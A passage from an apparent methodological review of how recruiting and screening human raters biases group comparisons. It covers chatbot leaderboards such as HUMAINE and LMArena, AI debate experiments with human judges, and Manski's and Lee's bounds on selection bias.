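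Eckman and colleagues recommend choosing characteristics that affect both who becomes an annotator and how people label, then finding reliable population figures for those characteristics. Annotators must also report them truthfully. On tasks with correct answers, copying an underrepresented group's labels would also copy its mistakes.

Neither POPQUORN nor the studies by Ding and Agis Lerner compared their annotators with a probability sample rating the same texts. Part of a dataset would be enough for such a comparison. If ratings vary as much in the target population as among POPQUORN's annotators, 200 older people from a probability panel, each rating 20 of the comments, would give their group's average for those comments to within about 0.08 points on the five-point scale. A researcher could compare that average with the older annotators' average for the same comments, and do the same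 for younger people, to see whether recruitment had changed the gap between the age groups.

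## Which chatbot people prefer, by age, ethnicity and politics

Developers also collect judgements by asking people to compare two chatbots. A leaderboard combines thousands of these comparisons into a ranking of the AI models behind the chatbots. Like ratings of offensive comments, these comparisons have no correct answers to check against, so the ranking depends on who votes.

### Leaderboards where anyone can vote

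On the best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, calls a tie or says both are bad. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) reports that people had cast more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025. AI companies often quote the rankings when they launch a model.

The public data include very little about the voters. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare groups of voters but could group them only by the language of the prompt. For the five pairs of models that divided people most, two language groups picked at random preferred opposite models 42 to 47% of the time. This disagreement may partly reflect the models' language skills rather than differences between the voters, since some models may write better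 Polish or Chinese than others.

More votes reduce chance error but not selection bias, although LMArena tells visitors that more votes make its leaderboard more "reliable and representative". Caoui describes LMArena's users as researchers, engineers and early adopters, and found that 21% of their English-language conversations were about maths or coding, compared with 5 to 12% of ChatGPT conversations. The French government's voting site has a similar problem. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's users are mostly people who were already interested in AI or digital tools.

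Unpaid visitors may also vote carelessly. Nobody knew how many real votes were careless, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a simulation that replaced 10% of a set of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Two of the three models examined moved five places in the ranking.

A leaderboard that records its voters' demographics can still have an unbalanced sample. Scale AI, a company that recruits people to produce training data, launched the leaderboard SEAL Showdown in 2025. The voters are its contributors, whose age and education it records. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives their median age as 31, with only 7.4% aged 55 or over and 88.6% holding a degree. Voting was voluntary and unpaid, but contributors got free access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

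### How HUMAINE recruited its voters

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that recruited 23,404 participants on Prolific in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to its participants and so benefits if recruited samples seem better than open voting. They released their data, so other researchers can check the results.

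The researchers divided participants into 22 demographic groups (strata) defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models over at least three exchanges. The participant then picked an overall winner or called a tie, and did the same for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

The number of people who took part is uncertain. The dataset has 119,890 judgements, which at five per comparison makes 23,978 comparisons, or barely more than one for each of the 23,404 "participants". Yet people could take part once for each stratum they belonged to, and again in later rounds. Either few people did so, or the "participants" are completed sessions. If many people took part more than once, the margins of error are too small, because the analysis has no term for an individual's habits.

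### From votes to a ranking

The analysis gives each model a skill score shared by all participants. It then adds adjustments for a participant's age, ethnicity and politics. For one participant comparing models A and B, A's advantage is

advantage = (A's skill − B's skill) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) ÷ √3

where "adjustments" means the sum of a model's three adjustments for that participant. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. If the advantage is *h*, the chances of the three outcomes are

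A wins: e^*h* ÷ Z

tie: *v* ÷ Z

B wins: e^−*h* ÷ Z

Here *v* measures how readily people call ties. Dividing by Z, the sum of the three numerators, makes the chances add up to 100%.

Small groups produce noisy adjustments, so the analysis pulls adjustments towards zero when the data are thin. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and a model with shared and group-level parts like this one is a hierarchical model. A simplified version multiplies each raw adjustment by

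*t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²)

where *t* is the typical size of adjustments for that characteristic and *s* is the standard error of this one. Suppose *t* is 0.10 and older people's votes suggest an adjustment of 0.20 for some model. With plenty of data and a standard error of 0.05, the adjustment becomes 0.16. With little data and a standard error of 0.20, it becomes 0.04. The analysis estimates *t* separately for age, ethnicity and politics, so a characteristic with no consistent pattern ends up with small adjustments for every group.

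The last step is post-stratification. Petrova and colleagues averaged each model's adjustments across groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. They describe these shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so the shares for political groups must come from another source. They then calculated each model's expected score from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

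Which chatbot wins overall can depend on how the age groups are weighted. Suppose A's advantage is +0.12 among younger people and −0.18 among older people, and *v* is 0.22. Younger people would choose A 50% of the time, B 40% and a tie 10%. Older people would choose A 37% of the time, B 53% and a tie 10%.

| Younger people's share of the population | A's average advantage | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
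| 50% | −0.03 | B |
| 60% | 0 | Neither |
| 70% | +0.03 | A |

Nobody's preference differs between the rows, and no row's winner is the favourite of both age groups.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing a mixture of models that protects the least satisfied group. In the example, a company could give A to 38% of its users at random and B to the rest. Each age group would prefer its favourite to the model it was given by about 6 points on average, compared with 16 points for older people if everyone got A and 10 points for younger people if everyone got B. When Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to HUMAINE's votes, grouped by ethnicity, it raised the win rate in the least satisfied groups and lowered it modestly in the most satisfied.

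### What differed by age

HUMAINE's rankings differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older people.

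The ranking covers older models, and Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* later ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. A difference between age groups could persist with newer models, but only if it reflects a lasting preference for a certain kind of answer.

A shift in rank doesn't show how strongly two groups disagree, because many of HUMAINE's lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. In Prolific's earlier article on the project, *HUMAINE* (2025), age also came first, but ethnicity came ahead of politics. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement on age isn't independent confirmation. The difference between ethnicity and politics seems too small to rank one above the other reliably.

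People aged 55 and over rated 12.5% of comparisons as ties, compared with 9.7% for people aged 18 to 34. Each group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, so the margin of error on this 2.8-point difference is at most about 1.4 points if the comparisons were independent. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the margin would be wider if some people took part more than once.

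Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell the models apart. But the age groups judged different mixes of pairs, because an algorithm ran a separate tournament in each stratum and more often chose pairs whose outcome was hard to predict. If older people happened to get more closely matched models, they would call more ties even if they were just as good at telling models apart.

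The analysis also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so being over 55 changes a Black voter's preferences by the same amount as a white voter's. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In Britain, the tie rate for one combination of ethnicity and politics differed by 8.5 points from the rate predicted by adding the effects. The smallest combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had 26 observations, so its tie rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The larger British deviations may therefore be noise.

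SEAL Showdown seems to show a similar age pattern. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tied for first among users aged 18 to 30, ChatGPT led among those aged 30 to 50, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tied for first among those over 50.

Gemini's tie for first among Showdown users over 50 is weaker evidence of an age difference than it appears. Scale AI ranks one model below another only when their margins of error don't overlap. Smaller groups have wider margins, so more models tie for first. Since few of Showdown's users are over 50, Gemini could have tied for first in that group without winning a larger share of its votes than it won among younger users. Each model's share of the vote in each age group would be better evidence than its rank.

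### Preference or topic?

HUMAINE's participants chose what to talk about, so different age groups may have tested the models on different things. Suppose people of every age prefer model A to model B 60% of the time on coding questions and 40% of the time on health questions. If younger people ask about coding in 70% of their conversations and older people in 30%, and the rest are about health, A wins 54% of the time among younger people and 46% among older people, an 8-point gap that comes entirely from the topics.

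A researcher can remove the effect of topic by comparing age groups within each topic, or by weighting both groups to the same mix of topics. Petrova and colleagues used an AI model to label each conversation's topic. Health was the most common, at 12.9%, followed by sports, technology, cooking and the creative arts. They report no age differences within topics. The 2025 article, *HUMAINE*, had listed the connection between topics and demographics for later study.

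Whether to adjust for topic depends on the purpose, as it did for education and politics in the earlier cases. Adjusting suits a researcher studying whether older people have different tastes, but a company choosing a chatbot for older customers needs the unadjusted results, because it wants to know how the chatbot handles the questions those customers actually ask.

Other data suggest that topic could matter. Caoui found that LMArena voters liked complex language in answers about maths and coding but usually disliked it in practical advice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people recruited on Prolific held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Some demographic groups raised certain topics more often than others, although every topic attracted people from varied backgrounds.

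*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) studied the models' answers instead of people's votes. The researchers added the same questions to the end of thousands of real conversations, including those in PRISM. When the question was what salary to ask for, the average recommendation differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, while individual recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's demographics did. Groups that discuss different topics may therefore get different answers from the same model.

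The closest test of votes concerns profession rather than age. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 comparisons from SEAL Showdown. They measured how much knowing a voter's profession improved their predictions of votes, using a statistic that would average 209 if profession made no difference. The statistic was 393 before adjusting for topic and 305 after. The adjustment removed about half of the excess over 209, so topic explained much, but not all, of the apparent effect of profession.

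Even the remaining half may not be a difference in taste, because a label as broad as "health" groups different questions together. Doctors who asked about health often wanted to know about treating serious illness, while other people asked about sleep and exercise. Older and younger people could differ in the same way, with one group asking about blood pressure tablets and the other about building muscle.

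Giving everyone the same prompts avoids the problem. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 fixed prompts and chose among four fixed answers to each. The answers differed in values, for example by giving religious or secular advice on coping with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country.

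Zhang and colleagues also released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from people in the same countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. Ten people are too few to compare age groups on one prompt, but a researcher could pool the prompts. In the English conversations, all the answers came from one model, so these comparisons can show which kinds of answer each age group prefers, but not which chatbot.

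### Preference or experience with AI?

Older people may judge chatbots differently because they have used them less. HUMAINE's three characteristics don't include experience with AI, so the age adjustment includes any effect of experience that differs by age.

Judgements change over time even when the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanging models from 2023 and 2024, tracking voters by an identifier derived from their network address. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

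The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner, however, showed no trend in 2024, and the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner rather than ties. Experience may therefore affect how easily people are satisfied more than which model they prefer. If Prolific's members respond to experience as Chatbot Arena's voters did, experience is a less obvious explanation for HUMAINE's rank shifts. HUMAINE had no "both are bad" button, so participants who disliked both answers had to name a winner or call a tie.

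Researchers could use PRISM to test the explanation by comparing older and younger people who used AI equally often, because Kirk and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with AI models and how often they used them. However, the models date from 2023, and only 10% of participants said they were not familiar with such models at all, so the data include few beginners.

### Prolific members in every stratum

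The strata in Prolific's leaderboard, like the quotas described earlier, don't control which older people take part, although Prolific says the leaderboard reflects "the population rather than the sample".

In the two-model example, A wins by 0.03 in the population that is 70% younger. Suppose the older Prolific members, who gave A an advantage of −0.18, are unusually comfortable with technology, and A's advantage among all older people is −0.38. A's true average advantage is then 0.7 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.38, or −0.03, so B should win. A would still win after post-stratification, and the study would understate the disagreement between age groups by 0.20. If the older members differed from older people in general in the opposite direction, the study would overstate the disagreement.

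Like Prolific's representative samples, HUMAINE puts everyone aged 55 and over in one age group, which may include few people over 75. HUMAINE also didn't stratify or weight by education, which is another likely source of error. Kirk and colleagues found that even PRISM's "representative" British and American samples from Prolific differed somewhat from the census, and that PRISM's participants as a whole were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

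No one seems to have given the same chatbot comparisons to a probability sample. The survey by Zhang and colleagues matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, but its participants came from YouGov's opt-in panel. The participants in SEAL Showdown and Community Alignment are different people from those in HUMAINE, but they are also volunteers.

Researchers could run a useful test with just two of the 28 models instead of all 378 possible pairs. They could choose two that HUMAINE's age groups ranked differently, collect their answers to a fixed set of prompts, and show the answers to older and younger members of a probability panel. With about 600 people in each age group, each making one comparison, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the groups in how often one model wins. Giving Prolific members the same task would show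 whether their preferences differ from those of panel members in the same age group. Including people who have never used a chatbot, and asking everyone about their experience, would help separate the effect of experience from that of age.

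## Choosing the human judges in AI debate experiments

In an AI debate experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who doesn't know the answer reads the exchange and decides which side is right. Unlike a vote for one chatbot over another, this decision can be right or wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

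Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where the judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. If judges are right more often after debates, the opposing arguments have probably helped them. But accuracy also depends on who the judges are, and researchers often select them for skill, diligence or belief. This selection can change the gap in accuracy between groups as well as the average accuracy.

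### Debating students and screened annotators

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mostly used human debaters as stand-ins for future AI systems. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. All 19 participants worked for New York University and could serve as either debaters or judges. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy.

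In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters and recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds people by referral. They kept 21 of the judges after a training phase and a test. These 21 were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

Khan and colleagues selected judges by how often each person agreed with the other annotators and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select judges by their correct answers, because they wanted methods that work when nobody has an answer key.

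Choosing judges who often agree with other annotators can still select for accuracy. Suppose the other annotators are right 85% of the time on two-choice questions, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with another annotator on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of questions. A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree on only 64%. But if most annotators share a mistaken belief, choosing judges this way excludes people who don't share it.

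### People with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their beliefs because they wanted to know whether debate helps people who already have strong views on a subject. Judges marked a claim about COVID-19 as true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with an AI model, and then answered again. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

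The researchers selected the judges in several steps. They defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

| Stage | People | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible on Prolific | 39,736 | For or against COVID-19 vaccines, good English, living in the United States |
| Belief survey | 650 | Valid response |
| Shortlist | 158 | Clear and consistent answers, demographic balance |
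| Consultancy judges | 68 (34 per belief group) | Thorough answers, adequate time spent |
| Debate judges | 51 | Thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning |

About one in ten of the people surveyed became judges. Rahman and colleagues also removed incomplete and unusually short sessions, which left 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Mainstream: before → after | Sceptical: before → after |
|---|---|---|
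| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% correct | 62.0% → 69.0% correct |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 56.0% correct | 59.3% → 64.3% correct |

Mainstream judges and sceptics were about equally accurate after debates, but sceptics were 8 points more accurate after consultancy. Accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by about 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptics, a contrast the paper's abstract emphasises.

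There may be no group difference to explain. Even if all 896 sessions were independent, the 10-point contrast would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and the real margin is probably wider because each judge did several sessions. The researchers tested whether the effect of belief differed between debate and consultancy and got p = 0.13. Neither belief group was significantly more accurate than the other in debate or consultancy.

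Even if the contrast is real, it could come from how the judges were filtered. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions, but only the 51 whom the researchers rated most highly went on to debate. If most of those dropped were weak judges from the mainstream group, debate would seem to help that group more, even if it helped both equally. Comparing the consultancy scores of the 51 who stayed and the 17 who left, separately for each belief group, would help check this, though with so few people it would reveal only a large effect.

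The earlier cuts are harder to check because they happened before anyone had judged a claim. Adding a few claims to the belief survey would have shown whether the 582 people who didn't become judges had a different accuracy gap from the 68 who did. The judges also came from two groups with consistent beliefs, so the results may not apply to people with mixed views, such as those who trust masks but doubt vaccines.

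### How a skill threshold shrinks a gap

A qualification test admits people who score above a threshold. Suppose skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, with an average of 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the true gap is 0.5. A researcher keeps only people whose skill is above 0.5.

The average skill of those who pass is

group average + (height of the bell curve at the threshold ÷ share of the group above the threshold)

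In the first group, the curve's height at the threshold is 0.352 and 30.9% of people are above it, so those who pass average 0 + 0.352 ÷ 0.309 = 1.14. In the second group, the threshold falls at the group's average, so those who pass average 0.5 + 0.399 ÷ 0.5 = 1.30. The gap between the two groups' averages is therefore 0.16 among those who pass, down from 0.5.

The gap between the groups shrinks because the test removes more people from the first group, 69% against 50%, and those it removes are less skilled. If the groups averaged 65% and 70% correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, those who passed would average 76.4% and 78.0%. A researcher who tested only them would report a gap of 1.6 points instead of 5.

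A stricter test shrinks the gap further.

| Threshold | First group passing | Second group passing | Gap among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| −1 | 84% | 93% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.09 |

The gap can disappear completely or change sign only if the groups have unequal spreads. For example, if the first group had a standard deviation of 1.5, its members above 0.5 would average 1.53, so it would look better despite being worse overall.

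Real tests are less precise. If half the variation in test scores within each group were noise, a threshold of 0.5 on the test would select judges with average skills of 0.73 and 1.06, a gap of 0.33. A short quiz therefore distorts the gap less than a long, accurate one with the same pass mark, but it also selects less skilled judges.

Filling equal quotas from groups of different sizes can create a skill gap between them, because the researcher can be choosier with the larger group. Suppose 500 of the 650 people in the COVID-19 survey had held mainstream views and 150 had been sceptics, and the researchers had picked the 34 top scorers from each group. They would have kept the top 7% of the mainstream group and the top 23% of the sceptics. If the two groups were equally skilled and the screening measured skill perfectly, the mainstream judges would have been 0.6 standard deviations more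 skilled on average. If the screening correlated with skill at only 0.3, the gap would have been 0.18 standard deviations.

### Approval rates in two experiments from 2026

Passing an approval-rate filter probably depends more on diligence than on skill at weighing arguments, so the filter may barely change a gap in skill between demographic groups. If approval correlated with skill at 0.2 within each group, a filter that admitted 31% of one group would reduce the gap only from 0.5 to 0.49. The effect could be larger if researchers rejected one group's work more often for reasons related to the task, such as older people taking too long.

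In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) required a 100% approval rate on Prolific. A rule this strict can favour newcomers. Suppose researchers reject one submission in 200 at random, and the approval rate is the share accepted. Someone with 10 submissions has a 95% chance of a perfect record, but someone with 500 has an 8% chance. A 95% rule would admit almost everyone with 500 submissions. If older people have been on the platform longer than younger people, a 100% rule would exclude a larger share of them, and those it admitted would be less experienced than older people on the platform in general.

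Each participant in that study judged one debate about a detective story. Persuasive tricks by one side shifted verdicts towards that side by about 9 points on average. People who twice misunderstood the aim of the task could not start. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers excluded two for failing a question about the story and 29 for reading faster than 400 words a minute.

Even after this screening, the remaining 369 were right only about 52% of the time. When nearly everyone does little better than guessing, their scores may not show a real difference in skill between groups. Choosing judges by their stated experience would not have helped. People who said they were very familiar with detective puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity, though this was one of several comparisons and may be due to chance.

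Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required judges to have an approval rate of at least 95% and English as a first language. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. The researchers excluded some people for finishing too quickly or failing an attention check, which asked about the content of the debate and so may also have tested comprehension. When one belief group was too large, they used a script to remove some of its responses at random. This changed only the balance between the groups, whereas keeping the most thoughtful members would also have changed the kind of people in each group.

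Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The researchers recruited separately for each condition, and average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, so the two conditions may have attracted somewhat different people. Such differences matter less for the improvement during debate, because the same people answered before and after.

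The study's two belief groups were people who were right about a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and people who were wrong about it. Before the debate, 62% of those who were right and 20% of those who were wrong answered a more specific question correctly. Afterwards, 70% and 44% did. The gap shrank by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

Much of that gap follows from the design, because someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to get related questions wrong. The same person might be right about exoplanets and belong to the other group on that topic. Unlike people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19, these groups aren't two lasting kinds of people.

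### Too few judges to compare demographic groups

None of these five studies has the statistical power to compare demographic groups. Carro and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, but they did so to test whether the effect of each method depended on prior belief. The studies by Michael and Khan had so few judges that one or two people could determine whether the results showed an age gap.

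If half of the 51 debate judges in the COVID-19 study were women, and judges' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest gender gap the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 14 points. Liu and colleagues had more participants but only one verdict from each, so the smallest gender gap they could reliably detect was also about 14 points. Their participants averaged 32 years old, and only 18 of the 400 were 55 or over, so a comparison of those 18 with everyone else would have a margin of error of about 24 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, each judging one debate.

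### When a selected pool is the right one

If a company will use a test to hire the people who supervise its AI systems, its target population is the people who pass. In the example above, the correct gap for that company is 0.16, and if it used 0.5 it would expect a difference about three times too large.

The rest of the recruitment has to match as well. A permanent job and a 15-minute task on Prolific attract different applicants, and the same pass mark can leave a different gap if the applicants' skills are distributed differently. Training can also change the gap. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after each debate because they wanted to test the method with judges who were as effective as possible. That makes sense if future supervisors will also get training and feedback.

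A selected pool of judges is the wrong basis for a claim about the public. If a news site showed AI debates to readers who doubt vaccines, its audience would include people who give careless or contradictory survey answers, and Rahman and colleagues screened such people out. They acknowledge that their judges do not represent the American population.

The choice of people also affects comparisons between human and AI judges. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right after 69.8% of debates and people were right after 70.1%. The difference is so small that stricter or looser screening of the people could have put either side ahead. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, AI judges without assigned beliefs were right about 80% of the time before they read any debate, compared with 48% for people. But the researchers had chosen subjects unfamiliar to most people, and a company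 supervising AI work in those fields might hire specialists instead.

Researchers who want results both for all applicants and for those who pass a screening test can also admit a random sample of those who fail. If 120 of 300 applicants pass, they could admit all 120 and a random 36 of the other 180. The results from the 120 estimate the demographic gap among judges at a company that uses the test. Counting each of the 36 five times and adding them to the 120 gives an estimate for all 300 applicants, though a less precise one.

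## How far selection could have moved a measured difference

A researcher can't measure the selection bias in a difference between groups if nobody has given the task to a probability sample. The researcher can still calculate how large the bias could be, or how strong differential selection would have to be to account for the whole difference. A hypothetical study can show how the main methods work.

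A researcher draws 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults at random from a country's population and invites them to judge 20 headlines. Anyone who gets at least 16 right counts as a reliable judge. Of those invited, 600 younger and 300 older people take part. Of these, 396 younger people (66%) and 222 older people (74%) are reliable, a measured gap of 8 percentage points in favour of older people.

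### Sampling error and selection error

The usual margin of error for this gap is

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 600 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 300) = 0.062

or 6.2 points. The researcher would report that older people are ahead by 8 points, and by somewhere between 2 and 14 points once chance is allowed for. That range ignores the 400 younger and 700 older people who did not take part. Inviting ten times as many people would cut the margin to 2 points, but if the same proportions stayed away, the researcher would still know nothing about 40% of the younger group and 70% of the older one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this as the difference between statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows, and an identification problem, which remains however large the sample is.

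*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares two large surveys' estimates of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official figures. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and one run by the Census Bureau had about 75,000. By May 2021 their estimates were too high by 17 and 14 percentage points, respectively. A random sample of 250,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Both surveys also ranked the states incorrectly, so the errors didn't cancel out when states were compared.

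Election polls usually report only the sampling error. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculated a margin for one poll that covered both sampling and non-sampling error. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. The ordinary margin of error on Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was 2.5 points. With no assumption about how the voters who weren't interviewed would have answered, the total margin was 49.3 points.

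### Worst-case bounds

Manski's bounds come from splitting a group into people who took part and people who didn't:

population share = participants' share × participation rate + non-participants' share × non-participation rate

The study supplies every number on the right except the non-participants' share, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. For younger people, the minimum is 0.66 × 0.60 = 39.6%, and adding the 40% who did not participate gives a maximum of 79.6%. For older people, the minimum is 0.74 × 0.30 = 22.2%, and adding the 70% who did not participate gives a maximum of 92.2%.

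The gap is lowest if the older group is at its minimum and the younger group at its maximum, and highest in the opposite case:

22.2 − 79.6 = −57.4 points

92.2 − 39.6 = +52.6 points

The interval is 110 points wide, the sum of the two groups' non-participation rates, so the data alone don't show which age group is better. If participation were equal in both groups, an 8-point gap would keep its direction in the worst case only if at least about 93% of the people invited took part. Even these bounds assume that the answers are genuine, and bogus respondents would add further error.

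Statisticians have long known about this kind of calculation but mostly avoided it. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested something similar for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later played the idea down because it allowed for errors so large that the results were not useful. Manski answers that wide bounds are a finding, because they separate what the data establish from what the researcher has assumed.

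Dominitz and Manski show that knowing participants' ages, education and other characteristics does not narrow these bounds unless the researcher also assumes something about the non-participants in each category. The bounds also require scores with a natural minimum and maximum. Without further assumptions, a group's average reaction time has no upper bound, because a non-participant could in principle take any length of time.

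### Narrowing the bounds with stated assumptions

A researcher who finds bounds 110 points wide uninformative can add assumptions one at a time to narrow them. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption shrinks the bounds, so that readers can use the narrowest bounds whose assumptions they believe.

| Assumption about non-participants in each age group | Younger people | Older people | Gap (older minus younger) |
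|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6–79.6% | 22.2–92.2% | −57.4 to +52.6 |
| No more reliable than participants | 39.6–66% | 22.2–74% | −43.8 to +34.4 |
| Between 50% and 80% are reliable | 59.6–71.6% | 57.2–78.2% | −14.4 to +18.6 |
| Within 10 points of participants | 62–70% | 67–81% | −3 to +19 |
| Up to 10 points less reliable, never more | 62–66% | 67–74% | +1 to +12 |
| Exactly as reliable as participants | 66% | 74% | +8 |

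The assumption in the second row, that participants are at least as able as non-participants, fits most of the evidence from earlier cases, in which better educated people and people with better memories were more likely to take part. It lowers the maximum for each group to the share among participants. It doesn't raise the minimum, because every non-participant could still be unreliable, so it leaves an interval of 78 points. The researcher can determine the sign of the gap only by also limiting how far behind the non-participants can be.

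If non-participants are between 0 and *d* points less reliable than participants, the gap lies between 8 − 0.7*d* and 8 + 0.4*d*. Older people stay ahead as long as *d* is below 11.4 points. If non-participants are exactly *d* points less reliable in both groups, the gap is 8 − 0.3*d*, and *d* would have to be about 27 points to remove it.

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Most published gaps belong in the last row of the table, though researchers usually don't say so. The interval must also account for sampling error. Adding the 6.2-point margin at each end widens the interval of +1 to +12 to roughly −5 to +18, so the sign is in doubt again.

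Randomising the invitation can narrow the bounds without any assumption about non-participants. Suppose a researcher invites half of the older people to a "news quiz" and the other half to a "short paid task". Half of each group takes part, and 90% of the quiz participants are reliable, compared with 40% of the paid-task participants. The worst-case bounds on the share of older people who are reliable are then 45 to 95% from the quiz group and 20 to 70% from the paid-task group. Because the invitations were assigned at random, both bounds apply to the same population, so the true share must lie between 45 and 70%. Manski gives a similar calculation for patients treated by different doctors. The method works only if the wording affects who takes part and not how well they do.

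### Lee's trimming bounds

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds for randomised experiments in which the treatment affects whose results the researcher sees. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) sets out the reasoning. Lee's bounds concern the effect on people who would provide results whether or not they received the treatment. The group with more participants also contains extra people who took part only because of the condition they were assigned to. The researcher knows how many extra people there are but not who they are, and so removes that many scores from the top or the bottom of the group's range.

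In the headline study, 60% of younger people and 30% of older people took part. To match the older group's rate, we have to remove 300 of the 600 younger participants, because the extra share is (60 − 30) ÷ 60, or half.

1. Remove 300 reliable younger people. That leaves 96 reliable people out of 300, or 32%, and the gap is 74 − 32 = +42 points.
2. Remove all 204 unreliable younger people and 96 reliable ones. Everyone left is reliable, and the gap is 74 − 100 = −26 points.

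The interval from −26 to +42 is much narrower than Manski's, but it describes fewer people. It also depends on monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment affects participation in only one direction. This means that everyone who takes part under the condition with fewer participants would also have taken part under the other.

For age, monotonicity would mean that every older participant would also have taken part if they had been young. Someone who joined because retirement left them with free afternoons violates this assumption. The assumption is also hard to interpret, because a researcher cannot assign a 70-year-old to be young. Lee's method also relies on random assignment to make the two groups alike before the treatment, but younger and older people differ in education, experience and much else.

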